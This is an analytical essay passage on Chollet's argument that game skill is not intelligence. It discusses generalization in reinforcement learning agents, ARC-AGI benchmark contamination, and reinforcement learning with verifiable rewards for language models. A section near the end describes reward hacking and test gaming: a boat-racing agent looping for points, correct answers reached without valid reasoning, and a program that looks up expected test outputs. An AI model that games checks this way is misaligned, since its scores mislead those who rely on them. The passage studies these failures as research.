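In most of these tests, the program stops learning before the game changes, so the tests measure only how well its existing rules work in the changed game. Cobbe and colleagues mention one exception, a benchmark based on *Sonic the Hedgehog* that lets a program practise for up to a million steps during the test.

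Even a table can learn the changed ball game, because Q-learning's convergence theorem still applies when the paddle is raised. But the table has to correct its entries one by one. Trying every action in every situation again takes up to three million samples, although subtracting three from the recorded height would correct the whole table at once. A learner without a general rule is therefore also slow to relearn when the game changes.

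Networks can reuse some of what they have learned. Farebrother and colleagues trained a DQN network with *regularization*, a set of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. When they continued its training on similar versions of the game, it needed considerably less experience than usual. So the features it had learned were useful in the new versions, even though DQN's finished policies coped badly with them.

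The outcome in CoinRun can also change if the agent keeps learning. The 2023 paper on the moved coin tested a second agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without any information about rewards there, and reports that it did go for the coin. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) describes a method that first learns from 500 CoinRun levels and then adapts to harder ones. Its internal model of the game reproduced enemies that appeared only in the harder levels, while the models it was compared with left them out. This is evidence that the model can represent new enemies, but not that the agent responds well to them.

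People had 15 minutes to get used to each change in the altered Atari games, but Blüml and colleagues gave the agents no practice with the changes. It is therefore unknown how long DQN would have needed to recover from a three-pixel shift, though this would be simple to test.

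## Whether training on many games makes a learner general

Each program in these tests had practised one game, or levels from one generator. Step 6 of Chollet's argument is the broader claim that building such systems is not progress toward generality, because their builders do not find a method with wider uses.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes DreamerV3, a learning program that handled more than 150 tasks with a single set of training settings. In Chollet's terms, DreamerV3 is a general method for turning experience into skill, but it had to learn a separate policy for each task from fresh experience. A single policy that practised many games and then coped with new ones would be a more serious challenge to step 6.

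### Sampling tasks as well as situations

Chollet's table is built from sampled situations in one game, but a developer can also sample from many games. Suppose a program gets a different game every few minutes for the equivalent of a century. Memorizing any one game would help it little. It would benefit more from methods that work in most games, such as trying out the controls, noticing what earns points and repeating it. With enough games, the program might acquire the ability to learn, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

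The best-known statement of this hope is *Reward is Enough* (2021), in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesised that maximizing reward in a rich enough environment could by itself produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including generalization. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predicted that AI systems would come to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world.

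A small change to the ball game shows how practice across tasks can produce learning within one. At the start of each game, a coin toss decides whether the "left" and "right" buttons work normally or are swapped, and the player doesn't see the result. A table with the three original numbers cannot play this well, because the correct button for a given row varies from game to game. The solution is to add a fourth number that records whether the buttons are normal, swapped or still unknown, which expands the table to three million rows. While the fourth number is "unknown", the best entry is to press a button and see which way the paddle moves. After that, the table uses the rows for normal or swapped buttons, depending on the result.

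No entry in this table changes during play, yet an observer would see a player that experiments, learns the controls and then uses them. Researchers call training for this behaviour *meta-reinforcement learning*. The learner needs some memory of the current game and training games that differ in ways it can discover.

The example also supports Chollet. A game drawn at random, with its rules hidden, is one larger game in which the player cannot see everything. The first four steps of his argument apply to this larger game too. If, after training, the "left" button started moving the paddle two columns, the fourth number in the table would have no value for that rule.

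Chollet's notion of developer-aware generalization is an answer to the objection. A known generator of whole games, like CoinRun's generator of levels, only widens the range of situations from which training samples are drawn.

Training on a wider range of games still makes a difference in practice. With twenty hidden yes-or-no rules instead of one, there are about a million versions of the ball game. Since each rule can be on, off or still unknown, the table needs some 3.5 × 10¹⁵ rows, more than anyone could fill. A network that does well after practising a small share of the versions must have found something more compact, such as a method of testing each rule in turn. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether such a method still works for kinds of rules that the generator never produces.

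### XLand

DeepMind built a generator of this sort, called XLand, and Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) described it in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. An XLand task has three parts:

- The *world* is a walled three-dimensional landscape of tiles and ramps, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours.
- The *game* gives each player a goal, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent". The generator assembles goals from about 200 basic conditions.
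- The *co-players* are up to two other programs, which may help, compete or do nothing.

A world of nine by nine tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts, and the conditions allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. Each task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns one point for every step on which its goal is met. It sees the world from its own viewpoint and receives its goal as an input, but not its reward.

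As with the combination lock, the agent learned very little from an unlimited supply of tasks alone. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for a beginner, so the researchers filtered them. Before training on a task, the system ran it ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that pressed buttons at random. It kept the task only if the agent did better than the random player but did not yet score highly. The researchers also rewarded early agents for achieving a goal and then undoing it, which made them explore. Without these measures, the agent did not learn a meaningful policy.

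For the main test, Stooke and colleagues held 11,746 tasks out of training, pairing each of 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven different sets of co-players. They also held out 42 tasks they wrote by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

The final agent had practised about 700,000 games. It earned some reward on 95 per cent of the held-out tasks, and on all those that people could solve. This is a weak test, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough to pass. A more demanding test compares the agent's score on each game with that of the best mixture of DeepMind's own trained agents. The agent reached at least 82 per cent of that score on nine-tenths of the games. On the hand-written tasks, it averaged 585 points out of a possible 900, which is at least 65 per cent of what perfect play would earn.

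This range is much wider than that of any policy trained on one game. The capture-the-flag result is especially good evidence against a plain lookup table, because the agent had never practised that game. But Stooke and colleagues generated the training tasks in much the same way as the test tasks and then removed duplicates, so the main test measures local generalization across whole tasks rather than across situations. Many of the hand-written tasks are a harder test because they are outside the training distribution or extremely rare in it, though they use the same objects, controls and conditions.

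### Learning a new task in a few tries

The XLand agent had only one try at a task, but its successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), could try again. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by a DeepMind team, describes AdA and a new version of XLand with hidden rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they touch. The player may not know what triggers a rule, what it produces, or both.

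AdA plays each task several times in a row. Each try lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the world resets but AdA keeps its memory. AdA got one to six tries per task in training and up to 13 in the tests. Its network did not change during the tests, so any improvement from one try to the next had to come from its memory, as in the ball game with swapped buttons.

In one task, AdA had to find out which objects to combine, and some combinations were dead ends. It experimented when it had one or two tries and went to the right objects more directly when it had more. After eight tries, it scored nearly as well as a copy of AdA that had received extra training for the test tasks.

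Additional tries improved AdA's score on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator. On 30 hand-written tasks, both AdA and human players improved with more tries, and AdA improved at least as steeply on most of them. The comparison is rough, because the human players complained of lag and a few tasks probably required finer control than they could manage.

This result depended on the type of network and the number of training tasks. Networks that could access information from particular earlier moments adapted, but an ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into one running summary, did not. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results on new tasks than training on a pool of 200 million, mostly on the tasks where AdA was weakest. The difference was greater for the larger of two networks, which suggests that large networks overfit to a small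 pool of tasks just as CoinRun players overfit to a small set of levels.

AdA succeeded without densely covering its test tasks in any literal sense. Training lasted 100 billion steps and a try takes at least 75, so AdA can have practised at most about a twentieth of its 25 billion tasks. Those 25 billion were only about one in 4 × 10²⁹ of the tasks that the generator could produce, so a table with an entry for every history would have been almost empty.

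Yet one failure fits Chollet's view well. In a task called Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. People could solve it, but AdA could not. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. This is weak evidence, since it is only one task and AdA may have failed for some other reason. If the rarity was the cause, AdA had learned only how to find out the kinds of things that its training tasks regularly hid, which is much less than learning how to learn.

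### Recordings of a thousand games

XLand's tasks all share one set of controls and one kind of world. Commercial video games differ much more, but developers can seldom run them fast or generate new ones. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used recordings instead. Some players' published videos show, in one corner, a small picture of their controller that lights up as they press buttons. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of these videos, extracted the button presses automatically, and discarded stretches in which the player did little. That left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

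NitroGen learns to predict what the player in the video did next, a method called *behaviour cloning*, and receives no reward. It produces the next 16 controller actions from a single frame, because the researchers found no benefit in showing it more than one past frame. It therefore has no memory of the current game and cannot learn from one attempt to the next the way AdA does.

The researchers tested NitroGen on 30 tasks in ten games without extra training. It completed a fair number of them, and did about as well in games that generate new levels each time as in games with fixed layouts it might have memorized. This is evidence that it generalizes within games.

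The test on unseen games worked differently. Magne and colleagues left one game out of the training videos, then trained NitroGen further on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared the result with an identical network that started from nothing and received the same play and the same computing power. They did this for two games:

| Unseen game | Tasks | Improvement over starting from nothing |
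|---|---|---|
| Top-down dungeon game | average | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game | average | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of play | combat | 52% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of play | navigation | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of play | specific to this game | 5% |

The "up to 52%" in the paper's summary is the best result in the better of two games. It is a relative improvement, so a rise in the success rate from 25 to 38 per cent would count as 52 per cent.

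This control is good because the two networks differed only in whether they had seen the other games. It shows that practice on many games carries over to a new one, so step 6 is too strong if it means that such practice is worth nothing elsewhere. But the benefit depended on what the training data covered. Action role-playing games made up about 35 per cent of the videos, and most of them involve fighting and moving about. The practice gave almost no benefit on the mechanics that set the new game apart. A general learner would be most useful on such mechanics, where its earlier games give the least direct help.

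### How far the benefit reaches

Research on such systems has grown quickly. Luo and colleagues group NitroGen with SIMA 2, DeepMind's successor to its agent SIMA, which follows written instructions in many different games. Other researchers use generated worlds to get around the shortage of games. For Game2Player, a program adapted web games into 568 environments with 3,436 tasks, and other programs played them to produce training data. Player-1 practised in sixteen artificial environments. The survey reports these results, among others:

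| System | Training | Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | recorded play, then practice in one game | two new quests in the same game | 34% and 48% before practice | 80% and 84% |
| Game2Player | 307 hours of play in adapted web games | a separate set of games | 30% before training | 53% |
| Player-1 | 6,044 recordings, then sixteen artificial environments | Minecraft tasks | 13% for the best rival | 38% |
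| Small model taught by hand-written players | two or three browser games | first task in two other browser games | at most 19 and 12 of 30 runs | 26 and 24 of 30 runs |

Gamer's gain is the largest, but its quests come from a game it had already trained on. The last row is a better test of performance in new games. Each game in that row also had a second task, which no system completed because it needed more steps than the test allowed. On partial progress, the small model was well ahead of its rivals in one game and slightly behind in the other.

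These figures do not show what carried over to new games. A system that has learned to aim a camera with a mouse will do better in most new games, even if it has learned nothing about how to learn. A study of 120 training runs, which Luo and colleagues also summarise, tried to separate these effects by varying the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model. Early in training, the models improved in nearly all worlds, apparently because they were learning to use the controls. Later, they improved only in the training worlds and related ones. Training on a wider variety of worlds helped in related worlds but did little in distant ones.

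One would expect this pattern if training on many games widens the sampled region and the benefit fades outside it. NitroGen's three figures for combat, navigation and game-specific tasks also fit the pattern, as does AdA's trouble with tools. All of these results come from learners that practised games, so far more variety, or a different kind of network, might still change the pattern.

Generated worlds could supply more variety, since a program can produce any number of them. Dreamer 4 already trains its policy inside a network's learned imitation of a game. But a policy trained this way can learn to exploit the network's mistakes, which is useless in the real game. A generator that has learned from existing games may also combine their features endlessly without producing a mechanic that none of them contain.

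### Dense sampling in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet designed a test to make task sampling useless. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of puzzles with coloured grids. A solver is usually shown about three pairs of grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles that decide official scores are secret, so memorizing the public ones should help little.

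A generator can produce more examples of existing puzzles or create new puzzles. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) presents a program that makes unlimited examples for each of the 400 public training puzzles. In one of these, the grid has three pink rectangles on a cyan background, and the solver must give each a green border and colour any holes yellow. The program can move and resize the rectangles endlessly, but the rule stays the same. A solver with all these examples would have densely sampled the situations in 400 tasks, but would have nothing stored for a 401st. BARC, an earlier generator, creates many thousands of new puzzles by altering and recombining the programs behind existing ones.

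The ARC Prize Foundation believes that the latest reasoning models have benefited from sampling at this higher level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how it could work:

1. A model writes new puzzles of the same kind.
2. It tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers, which is easy because each puzzle has an exact solution.
4. Developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the cycle starts again.

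After training on millions of puzzles, the model would have little left to work out, because most secret puzzles would resemble one it had already seen. This helps only if the secret puzzles are similar to the public ones, as they were in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.

The Foundation thinks reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat further from their training data than older models could, and it does not claim that models look up the answers. Plain language models, which answer without a chain of reasoning, still do poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. In terms of the nearest-neighbour table, each stored puzzle now covers more similar puzzles, so fewer are needed to cover the whole range. Dense sampling and a real gain in generalization then both raise the final score, which does not show how much each contributed.

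The Foundation's direct evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Foundation gives models the grids as numbers and does not mention ARC-AGI or colours in the prompt, but Gemini wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", using ARC-AGI's colour code. Gemini is unlikely to have guessed this code by luck, and it did not take it from the common code for colours in computer terminals, where green is 2 and magenta is 5.

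This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC-AGI material and that Gemini recognized it from the format, but weak evidence for the rest of the account. The 400 training puzzles have been public since 2019, and people have written a great deal of code and commentary about them. ARC-GEN's published code, for example, uses 6 for pink and 4 for yellow. A model could have learned the colour code from such pages without training on a generated puzzle. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help much in finding a rule. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the exposure was accidental or deliberate, or how much it raised scores.

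NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition, trained its network heavily on artificial puzzles and scored 24 per cent on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so generated tasks evidently help. But the network also trained further on the examples in each puzzle during the test, so its score did not come from the artificial puzzles alone.

CompressARC, a much smaller program, had no earlier training. It starts with a random network for every puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description of the grids. It solved 20 per cent of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Training on other tasks cannot explain those scores, although its designers built in knowledge of what grid puzzles are like.

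Extra work during the test also raised the scores of models that had already finished training. The company Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in a program that repeatedly checks and revises its answers, which raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to 31 dollars. The extra work should have made little difference if training had already covered the secret puzzles so densely that nothing remained to be worked out. Dense sampling was therefore at most a partial explanation for Gemini's performance on ARC-AGI-2 at that stage.

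### Telling a general learner from a well-covered task space

A high score on new tasks from a known generator fits both explanations, so a useful test has to vary how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks. For example, someone could retrain AdA without any task in which one object can push or lift another, then give it Spacer Tool and a dozen similar tasks. A second copy would train on the full generator, including plenty of tool tasks. People would try the same test tasks to show that they are not too hard.

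If the first copy needed only a few more tries than the second, it would have learned to discover a mechanic that its training never contained, which a densely sampled task space cannot explain. If it failed while the second copy and the people succeeded, its ability to learn would not extend beyond its training tasks. The comparison should be repeated with other mechanics, because a learner could succeed by luck when one mechanic is missing from its training.

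The distance between tasks needs a measure that does not depend on how they look. *ARC-AGI-3* uses one to keep its games distinct. It treats two games as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. A researcher could apply the same measure to training and test tasks, and plot how quickly a learner's performance drops as the two sets share less. People also do worse on very unfamiliar tasks, so a general learner's performance may drop too, but only about as quickly as theirs.

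A fair comparison also requires that learners get equal help. REGENT, another system in the survey by Luo and colleagues, plays unseen games without further training by looking up examples in recordings of someone playing them. It resembles Chollet's table with a learned policy attached. A learner that gets no recordings and has to work out the rules itself faces a harder test, even if both end with the same score.

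Once a test is public, developers can add its mechanics to their generator, and a learner that failed will then pass. Each round of testing therefore needs mechanics that nobody had thought of when the learner was trained. A general learner would pass the first time it encountered them, while one that depends on dense sampling would fail each round until its developers extended the generator.

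## Tasks outside games that have a defined reward

The strong reading is that enough data gives maximum skill at any task with a defined reward, not only at games. But games have other advantages for training besides a defined reward. A program can easily replay a game, restart it from a saved point, and usually learn the result of a move within minutes. The rules stay the same during training, and losing harms nobody. A task outside games can have a clearly defined reward but lack most of these advantages.

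| Task | Cheap repetition | Resets | Fast feedback | Fixed rules | Harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | yes | yes | usually | yes | yes |
| Theorem proving with a proof checker | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Programming against tests | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Driving on public roads | no | no | partly | no | no |
| Medical trial | no | no | no | partly | no |

A program can check every step of a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A learner can return to any half-finished proof, and a wrong proof uses only computing time. With unlimited computing, it could find every proof up to a given length without learning anything, by checking every text up to that length. The strong reading is therefore true of theorem proving, but this exhaustive search is useless in practice, since 100 characters from an alphabet of 50 already allow about 10¹⁷⁰ texts.

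Programming is similar if someone has written tests for the finished program. The tests usually run in seconds, and the learner can make mistakes on an isolated computer. But much of what people want from commercial software, such as ease of use, is hard to put into a test.

A driving program could lose points for delays and collisions. It would get feedback on a bad turn at once, but the worst outcomes are too rare to learn from quickly. About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so the program would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A thousand cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take about 14 months to cover that distance, and a new version of the program would need a new test. In a simulator, as in a game, the program can easily repeat a task, start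 over and fail without harming anyone, but it then learns the best policy for the simulator, which may differ from the best one for the road.

In a medical trial, the reward could be 1 for each patient who is alive after five years. Researchers cannot return a patient to the starting condition to try a different treatment, and a bad choice can kill the patient. Survival also depends partly on chance, so small differences between treatments are hard to detect. If a new treatment raises survival from 70 to 72 per cent, a trial needs about 8,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The results take at least five years, and by then doctors may have changed the other treatments that patients receive.

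Games also have the advantage that a program is usually scored on the same game it practised. In mathematics, the next problem is usually new, so a table of solved problems would help little even if every entry were right. Maximum skill at mathematics therefore requires generalization.

### Learning from a checker

In a *verifiable domain*, a program can check exactly whether an answer is correct. Developers train language models in such domains, mainly mathematics and programming, using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), RLVR requires a task with a verifiable reward but no human feedback on the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct results, passed tests, valid proofs and simulator scores among the possible rewards.

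Training starts from a *base model*, which has already learned from a large amount of text, and repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several answers, say eight, each with its reasoning. It chooses words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A checker scores each answer. In mathematics, it typically reads the final result from a marked place and returns 1 if the result matches the known solution and 0 if it does not, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. In programming, it runs the tests.
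3. The training program compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), gives each answer an *advantage*:

A = (r − m) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are correct, m is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

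In the terms used for games, the situation is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word. A program can return to any earlier situation by restoring the text. But the reward comes only at the end, as in the combination lock, and each step offers a huge choice of actions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this huge choice as a key difference from Atari and Go, where programs often learn from scratch. A language model can find rewards only because the base model already writes plausible answers. This reliance on the base model also makes it hard for training to discover solutions that the base model is unlikely to write.

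If all eight answers to a problem fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of training. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight contains a success. *POPE* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop in which the model gets more reliable on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

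*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies a graph-search task that the base model never solved. Methods that gave more frequent rewards, encouraged varied answers or improved credit assignment all failed. Adding easier examples to the training set worked without any change to the algorithm, and the same approach works for a combination lock.

### Knowledge and exact feedback

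The more careful claim is that reasoning models can reliably automate a domain given enough knowledge of it and verifiable feedback. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that the feedback must be exact. As evidence, Chollet and colleagues cite two results from 2025: a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect result at the ICPC, a programming contest for university students.

Both results fit the claim, but neither shows maximum skill. A gold medal does not require full marks, and the ICPC result is a top score on one set of problems. The Olympiad is also an imperfect example of exact feedback, because human judges mark its written proofs. The knowledge condition is even harder to test, because nobody can tell whether a model has "sufficient" knowledge except by whether it succeeds. Any failure in a domain with a good checker can therefore be explained as a lack of knowledge.

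Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, created tasks for which models had little relevant knowledge. They turned Manufactoria, an old browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes, into programming puzzles in a language they invented. No model they tried in 2025, including GPT-5, could solve the hardest puzzles. On one family of puzzles, the small model Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 puzzles from that family, it solved essentially all of the 100 test puzzles. Practice made up for the missing knowledge, although the model already knew ordinary programming.

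Success depended on the form of the feedback. When only programs that passed every test earned a reward, the model never began to learn. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of tests passed. The programs improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fully correct ones still very rare. The researchers then switched to the all-or-nothing reward, and after some 450 steps with little visible progress, the model suddenly found the method and soon used it reliably. Partial credit is easy to give in programming because each problem has many tests, but grading the intermediate steps in mathematics takes a lot of work.

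### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Yue and colleagues measured this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones from the same collection. The figures are percentages:

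| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps improved performance about equally on practised and new problems. The next 300 added 16 points on the practised problems but only 3 on the new ones, as the modest reading predicts. Meanwhile, the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell slightly.

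The pattern was similar on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Given up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, does extend what the model can solve.

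One reply is that the training was too short. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a much longer training programme, whose developers reported progress on puzzles the base model did badly on. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL models with thousands of attempts on most questions. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Rare successes can disappear by chance, but chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, single attempts succeeded 96 per cent of the time for a ProRL model and 12 per cent for the base model, yet both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. The first version still led the base model on three other kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts tested, so longer training may have added some new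 ability.

Later work has found support for both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that, for 29 school-level problems a model got right only after training, the base model could solve every one within 64 attempts. But when the researchers continued another training run for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent, which they consider a modest gain in reasoning. The Manufactoria result is stronger evidence of new ability, because the base model solved none of those puzzles in 128 attempts each.

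Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer an explanation that could reconcile these findings. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time. It solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the success rate per step to 70 per cent, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The model can now sometimes solve a problem that had looked impossible, without having learned any new kind of step. To test this explanation, the researchers trained models on single operations in four unusual algebraic systems, then gave them chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that the base models had never solved in 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6 per cent at least one time in eight.

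Whether this is a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model with a 0.0024 probability of solving the problem on each attempt has about a 27 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and more than a 99 per cent chance in 2,048. Researchers who allow different numbers of attempts could therefore disagree about whether the base model could already solve the problem.

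A model that performs each step reliably may still fail to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that a model that practised greatest common divisors and polynomial roots separately did not improve on problems that combined them, and that accuracy was near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. Practising combinations seems to help. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a small model trained on problems linked in pairs solved 69 per cent of chains of three, against 40 per cent without that training. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers and unfamiliar forms of expression, but some forms remained difficult. Sun and colleagues also found that skills transferred well to problems that recombined them but poorly to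 problems that needed a different idea.

A few worked solutions can help a model more than further practice alone. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave models worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of their ability, then continued with RLVR. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5. A teacher supplied the ideas the models were missing, so this is better evidence that knowledge matters than that reward alone is powerful.

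These experiments used fairly small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and often far fewer. They do not settle what the largest systems gain from much longer training.

An answer would not settle the strong reading either. Wu and colleagues note that a language model normally gives every permitted text some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, it would therefore eventually write a correct answer to any problem that has one of permitted length, and could learn from it, unless training had meanwhile pushed that answer's probability towards zero. Like the Brute's guarantee in deterministic games, this does not help with any feasible amount of practice.

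### The reward as written

A learner that reaches maximum skill does so only for the reward as written. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. More practice could only have made it better at circling, because the reward itself was wrong. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was right but the training levels left the aim ambiguous.

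Checking only the final answer can also reward something other than what was intended. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Their trained model had solved six of them by final answer, but on two of the six, none of its responses contained valid reasoning. The same was true of the base model on one of six clear cases, so training may not have caused the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. During training, a lucky guess would earn the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

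In programming, a model that can see the tests could write a program that only looks up the expected output for each test input. The program would get a perfect score but fail on any input the tests did not include.

A score can also rise because the model learns which answers the checker accepts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain from short training to better answer formatting. In the algebra experiment, some Llama and Gemma models got worse at operations they had mastered, while their average reward went up. Because the reward counted the average, this decline matters only if the goal was to preserve every skill.

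### Which tasks the claim covers

With a feasible amount of practice, the strong reading holds for small games with fixed rules and a resettable simulator, such as the ball game. In large games and in contest mathematics and programming, practice can now produce very high skill, but nobody can show that it is the highest possible. The more careful claim about automation describes these fields much better than the claim about maximum skill does.

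Other tasks could join them if somebody pays to build a checker or a faithful simulator and to gather the necessary knowledge. This group includes much of software engineering, and driving to the extent that a simulator can reproduce how other road users behave. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will start with fields where they can assemble the data, computing and labour and earn a return. It calls drug discovery highly automatable because the field is mechanistic. That is plausible for the stages that a computer or laboratory can test quickly, but a promising drug still has to go through a trial with patients.

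The claim does not cover tasks whose outcomes are slow, expensive or dangerous to obtain and that nobody can simulate well. It also fails where the rules change faster than a learner can gather experience. Unlimited computing would not extend the claim to medical trials, because a computer could supply the missing data on what happens to patients only with a model of the body accurate enough to replace the trial.

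## What a high score shows about intelligence

Chollet argues in step 5 that high skill at a game is no evidence of intelligence, because a table could have the same skill. The table shows that a top score can't prove intelligence, but the score can still be evidence of it, just as a fever makes flu more likely even though other illnesses also cause fevers.

A high score is stronger evidence of general intelligence the more often general learners reach it compared with narrow ones. Suppose an observer thinks a program is equally likely to be either kind. If 90 per cent of both kinds reach the top score after unlimited practice, seeing that score leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If half of the general learners but only 1 per cent of the narrow ones reach it after ten minutes of practice, seeing it after that much practice raises the odds to 50 to 1 in favour of a general learner. The percentages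 are invented, but they show that step 5 is right about unlimited practice and wrong about scarce practice. Interpreting a score between these extremes requires knowing how much practice and built-in knowledge went into it, and Chollet proposes a formula that accounts for both.

### Chollet's formula

The formula measures information by the length of computer programs. H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given t as input. H(s | t) is close to zero if t contains all the information in s.

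Two programs matter for each task. *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill, θ (theta), in the test. *TrainSol* is the shortest program that gets the best possible score in the training situations. Chollet then defines three quantities, each as a fraction of the length of Sol:

- *Generalization difficulty* is the part of Sol that is still missing for someone who has TrainSol and the untrained learner: GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, untrained learner) / H(Sol).
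- *Priors* are the part of Sol that the untrained learner already contains: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | untrained learner)] / H(Sol).
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the learner receives in training. At step t this is H(Sol | learner at t) − H(Sol | learner at t, data at t). E is the sum over all steps, divided by H(Sol).

Chollet describes generalization difficulty in words as the fraction that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. The rest of his discussion depends on the formula's definition.

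The intelligence of a learner over a range of tasks is then

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E)]

Here ω (omega) is the value the evaluator places on the task. A *curriculum* C is one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula after which the learner reaches θ, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

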